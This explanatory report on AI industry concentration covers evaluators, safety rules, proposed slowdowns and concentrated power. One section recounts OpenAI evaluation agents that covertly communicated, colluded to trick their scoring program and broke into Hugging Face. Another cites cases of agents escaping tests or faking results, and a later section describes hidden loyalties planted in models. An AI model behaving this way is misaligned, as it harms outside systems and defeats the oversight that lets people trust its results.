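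Gyges (2026) criticizes that trust in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but its reports can still affect what others do. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the assessment led to calls for regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI.

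OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

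Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz welcomes the program overall but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

Still, the agreements give outsiders some protection. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

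### Whether followers cut safety work to catch up

The AI Safety Index ranking fits the idea that companies cut safety work when they fall behind, since the three leaders on safety were also among the strongest on capability. But a low grade doesn't show that a company cut anything. The company may never have had much of a safety program, and younger or smaller companies have had less time and money to build one.

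Changes over time are better evidence. Between the last two editions, grades fell for three of the five followers (xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu) and one of the three leaders (OpenAI). Meta's grade improved, while Alibaba's and those of the other two leaders stayed the same. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern. The Institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and the handling of serious incidents, which could have lowered some grades without any change in a company's safety work.

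Meta and SpaceX are the most useful comparison. Both have large amounts of compute, and their best models were one point apart on the Epoch index in September. Yet Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the safety index while rebuilding its lab, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. The fall may partly reflect xAI skipping the survey for the first time since the first edition. But the two companies were about equally far behind and made different choices, so being behind can't fully explain their safety practices.

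The leaders have also loosened their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Some tied any pause to their competitors' actions. This fits the race models in which close rivals at the front have the strongest reason to take risks, and it counts against the idea that reducing the field to its current leaders would be enough to protect safety work.

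### The July break-in and the risks from stronger models

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a model that only OpenAI's staff could use. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

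Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had unintentionally made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and the agents worked together to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The agents understood that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

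The incident is good evidence that stronger models bring new risks. Wijk and colleagues doubt that a single agent of similar ability could have done what the agents did together, even with much more time. A weaker model might have given up on the impossible tasks or failed to get into Hugging Face's systems. Few companies have enough compute to run tests on this scale, so the leaders are likely to meet such problems first.

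They are also likely to meet them before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Safety reports and pre-release tests, two columns of the comparison above, would therefore have given little protection. By September, AI labs could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside a test environment, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

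But the models' strength was only part of the cause. OpenAI set the impossible tasks, and its controls failed to keep the agents apart. Better precautions might have prevented an accident with the same models, and a careless company could have trouble even with weaker ones. Microsoft's draft rule that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules targets this kind of behavior, though a written rule can't replace working barriers.

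The public record may also make the leaders look worse than the others. OpenAI published a 37-page report and asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A similar accident at a company with no outside evaluators might never become public. METR has counted 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Comparing companies would also require knowing how many agents each runs and how closely it watches them.

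A follower that publishes a model's weights can't recall them if the model proves dangerous, as with Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The leaders mostly avoid this risk because they can limit access to a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The leaders are more likely to cause the first accident with a new capability, but a follower that publishes its weights can make the same capability impossible to contain.

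### Published rules and actual conduct

OpenAI scored highest for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index, which used evidence collected up to five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers rewarded it for a broad set of tests and for its work with outside testers, but a company can test thoroughly for the dangers it has listed and still run those tests unsafely. The reviewers also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely.

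Published rules also show little about who has the final say when safety conflicts with a launch date. The reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Even a delay is hard to interpret from outside, since a model such as Gemini 3.5 Pro could be late because of caution or technical trouble.

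Evaluators inside a company can check some of this, but only where their agreements allow it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't examine how OpenAI investigated the July incident or what it planned to change. A later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems was also outside their scope. Transluce will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results.

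## Laws, agreed slowdowns and concentrated power when few firms lead

Companies write their own safety frameworks and can weaken them, so safety depends heavily on what governments require. Together, the main laws in force in 2026 cover all the large American labs, but a follower that builds models efficiently, or a company that adapts someone else's model, can escape some of the duties. A slowdown should be easier to agree on when only a few companies lead, though it can't gain them more time than their lead over everyone else. Having so few leaders also gives a small number of people a lot of power.

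### Which companies the rules cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to publish a report before releasing a new one and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

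The European Union's AI Act also covers smaller developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their annual worldwide revenue. For Meta, the maximum would be almost $8 billion, based on its annualized third-quarter revenue.

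Laws that use compute thresholds treat similarly capable models differently. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but by Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, Grok 4 is over both the European and Californian thresholds, GPT-5 is over only the European one, and Kimi K2.5 is under both. GPT-5's estimate is uncertain enough that the model could also be over California's threshold, but Kimi K2.5 is well below it. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and from 2027 California's technology department must recommend whether to change the state's definitions.

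Companies that adapt another company's model get lighter treatment. SB 53 counts a developer's own computing, so Apple wouldn't be covered just because Google had trained Gemini with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If Gemini had taken 10²⁶ operations, Apple could use up to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ on changes before it took on a provider's duties, and those duties would cover only the changes. Apple trained its other models itself, so it would be their provider wherever it offered them in Europe.

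| Rule | Developers behind the frontier | Companies that adapt another's model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered above 10²⁶ operations | Covered if their own training passes 10²⁶ |
| AI Act, basic duties | Covered | Covered if they use over a third of the original compute |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed covered above 10²⁵ operations | The same one-third test, if the original model poses systemic risk |
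| US framework, June 2026 | Voluntary, reach unclear | Voluntary, reach unclear |

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Neither Apple nor Nvidia was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they comply.

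In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement to give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the result works like a licensing system. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the arrangement. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers Meta's or SpaceX's models, let alone Apple's.

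### Why a small field might find it easier to slow down

None of these rules limits how fast companies can develop AI. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter, eventually had 1,386 signatories. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem behind the request, which is that no lab wants to slow down alone.

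A smaller group of companies should find it easier to keep an agreed slowdown. Two companies have one relationship to manage, while five have ten. If each company had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them kept it would be 81 percent with two companies and 59 percent with five. Inspectors would also have fewer data centers to watch.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a scheme that depends on such inspections. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. Each company would have to limit the share of its compute spent on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. A company could earn money from the chips it moved out of research,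 as long as customers wanted that much more inference. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, argues that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development with almost no preparation. The small number of labs makes that claim more plausible, but auditors would still have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, and the same experiment can serve both.

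### Who supports a slowdown

On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on governments and companies to govern the pace of AI together. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed the call. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed slowing down two days before the essay.

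Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The accord has no penalties or deadlines. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg proposed and drafted it, and Huang helped gather support.

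In the table, a dash means that no position is established.

| Company | July statement | September call for a slowdown | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it | Amodei made it | Signed |
| OpenAI | Endorsed it | Altman backed it | Signed |
| Google | Employees signed | Hassabis backed it | Signed |
| Meta | Employees signed | – | Signed |
| SpaceX | – | Musk backed it | Signed |
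| Microsoft | Employees signed | Nadella backed it | Did not sign |
| Amazon | – | – | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | – | Huang opposed it | Signed |
| Apple | – | – | Did not sign |

Huang could oppose a slowdown and still sign the accord because the accord doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Nvidia also has an obvious commercial reason to oppose one, since a cap on research could reduce demand for its chips. Meta's position is less clear. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta named chief scientist of its new lab in 2025, responded to the July statement by saying that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. OpenAI's endorsement was also cautious. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company says only that it believes AI development may someday accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

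*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the September call into an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

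Support for a slowdown in principle hasn't turned into support for these proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they were received coolly outside Anthropic. Congress may become more receptive in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Other critics want a much greater slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

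### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic, acting on its own, postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

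Releasing its next model six weeks late could be a commercial sacrifice for Anthropic. The record score on the Epoch index rose by about 2.3 points a month between June and November, so a delay of that length could mean giving up roughly three points, which is how far Google was behind the leader in October.

The safety benefit looks much smaller when measured in time. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep testing new methods with help from the models they already have, and the training run that starts in January can probably use what they discover. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model suggests. Counting days also leaves out what Anthropic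 wanted to do with the time. If better security prevents someone from stealing the weights, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it hardly slowed progress.

Anthropic has also begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models' capabilities. Lifland estimates that if all developers did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

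Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation of models. But they are shorter than all the waits combined, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For example, if there were six more generations, as Häggström assumes, the 14-day waits would total 84 days, more than twice the estimated delay.

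Both estimates come from one group's model of how fast AI would improve itself, and Lifland acknowledges large uncertainty. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the exact number of days. By these estimates, a cap on research compute would have a far larger effect than postponing one training run.

### How soon followers catch up

Leaders that slow down by themselves also face a simple limit. Suppose they are L months ahead and reduce their speed to a fraction r of normal, while the followers carry on as before. The gap closes by 1 − r months every month, so the followers catch up after L/(1 − r) months. Over that time the leaders give up

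(1 − r) × L/(1 − r) = L months of progress.

With a three-month lead, the leaders could run at half speed for six months or at 80 percent speed for fifteen, but either choice delays the frontier by only three months. To gain more time, they need the followers to slow down too.

The number of companies that must agree therefore depends on how long a delay anyone wants. On the Epoch index in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI were within a month of the lead. Google, SpaceX, Meta and Moonshot were about half a year behind, and Thinking Machines, a startup, was within a year. An agreement between two companies could have delayed progress by a few months at most, and a year's delay would have required at least seven companies, one of them Chinese.

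American law could bind most of those seven, but not Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public American models in early December. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than either estimate of the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

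The limit holds only if followers can keep up their speed without the leaders' help. Chinese labs rely partly on foreign chips, and perhaps on the output of American models. If the leaders published less and the United States enforced its chip controls, followers might slow down too, and the leaders would gain more than L months. Amodei relies on this when arguing that the United States can afford some caution. But those measures could also make China less willing to negotiate, which would matter a lot if Lifland is right about how many years are needed.

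### Competition law

American companies could try to agree on a slowdown privately, but competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when rivals agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without examining its benefits. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

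Antitrust law becomes a bigger obstacle to an agreed slowdown when fewer firms lead the field. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86 percent of American business spending on APIs. The two could easily arrange and monitor an agreement to delay their next models, but most business customers would then be waiting for a better product while both companies kept charging for the old one. A similar agreement among ten small companies would look less suspicious, though it would also be less effective.

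Some forms of cooperation are much safer legally than others. Companies can jointly ask Congress for a law, and they can usually develop common tests and safety standards, which the signatories of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to do. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The legal risk rises when they discuss release dates or how much each company will train.

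Some in the industry have asked for an exemption from these rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Their suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption wide enough to permit a slowdown could also let companies fix prices or divide customers. A law that imposed a waiting period would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't need to agree with its rivals. An exemption would matter mostly for what companies want to do together before Congress acts.

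### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also objects, though Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation. Karpf doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei runs the company that is winning.

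Some of Amodei's proposals would favor the leading companies, but the waiting period would favor those behind them. Risk assessments, licensed testing and resident evaluators have fixed costs, so they would burden a startup more than Anthropic. The waiting period applies to models with significantly greater capabilities than existing ones, so a company that is catching up might not have to wait at all. Each time Anthropic moved ahead, it would go 60 to 90 days without help from its best model, and Meta or SpaceX could use that time to get closer.

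Larsen and Dean's cap would preserve the current order because it limits every company to the same share of its compute for capabilities research. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceX. If both could use only 15 percent of it for that research, OpenAI would still have 2.8 times as much to use. A fixed limit in H100-equivalents would narrow the gap, but the largest companies would have more reason to oppose it. Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on which kind of cap a government chooses.

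There is a separate dispute over rules on open weights. Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter in favor of open-weight models. In a reply quoted by Willison, it said it had never advocated a ban but called for action against large-scale distillation. Such action would hurt followers most, because they have more to learn from the leaders' models than the leaders have from theirs.

### Few companies, few people in charge

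A slowdown that left two companies far ahead would create another danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research organization Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a country. Coups have normally required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that does their work would remove that check.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. Someone inside a developer could give models a hidden loyalty, which might go unnoticed as armies and agencies adopted those models. Or a few people could have sole access to the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

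The number of leading companies matters most for the last two. If five companies have similar models, an executive at one of them has no unique advantage, and the others can help the authorities respond. An army that buys from several suppliers is also less vulnerable if one model is compromised. Most of that protection disappears if one company is a year ahead and keeps its best model private, even if it has many competitors.

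In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider the extreme case of merging all the Western labs. A single project would end the race between those labs, but China might respond by racing harder. The effect on security is unclear, since one project is easier to guard but a more attractive target. The merger would clearly concentrate power, because no rival lab would remain to expose or resist an abuse. They tentatively conclude that merging would be a mistake. Their reasoning applies less strongly to a field of two, where each company can still watch the other.

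Competing companies aren't fully independent checks, however. Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips, and SpaceX rents it whole data centers. Control inside the companies is also concentrated. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold power through a special share, and Zuckerberg controls Meta. Control of five companies may therefore rest with perhaps a dozen people, several of whom do business with one another.

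AI development can be slowed while power is spread more widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 while distributing power across more companies and countries. Doing this by voluntary agreement would be hard, and each additional company would make it harder. Government enforcement would make it easier, but the outcome would then depend heavily on how governments use their power over the companies.

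### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. The government then asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. Lawfare's analysis treats these events as the main reason to call the voluntary framework a licensing system.

This is good evidence that the state can control a leading company when it wants to. Anthropic was one of the most valuable private companies in the world, with revenue of more than $100 million a day that quarter, yet it could not sell its best products for almost three weeks under rules written for exports. The episode supports the AI Futures Project's claim that Washington could enforce a slowdown without much preparation. It is weaker evidence that the government could control research, because a company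 can keep using and improving a model it is not allowed to sell.

Officials could abuse the same power. One who wanted exclusive access to the best AI, or to punish a company for its politics, would need to pressure only two or three firms. Having a second leading firm gave customers little protection in June, because the government restricted OpenAI as well. Amodei's November outline would give the government explicit authority to block models but require a defined process for using it. Lifland supports that authority but expects many disputes over individual decisions.

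The government's leverage also depends on how a company distributes its models. Anthropic could withdraw its models because they run on servers it controls or rents. If it had published the weights, it could not have recalled them, even under a government order.
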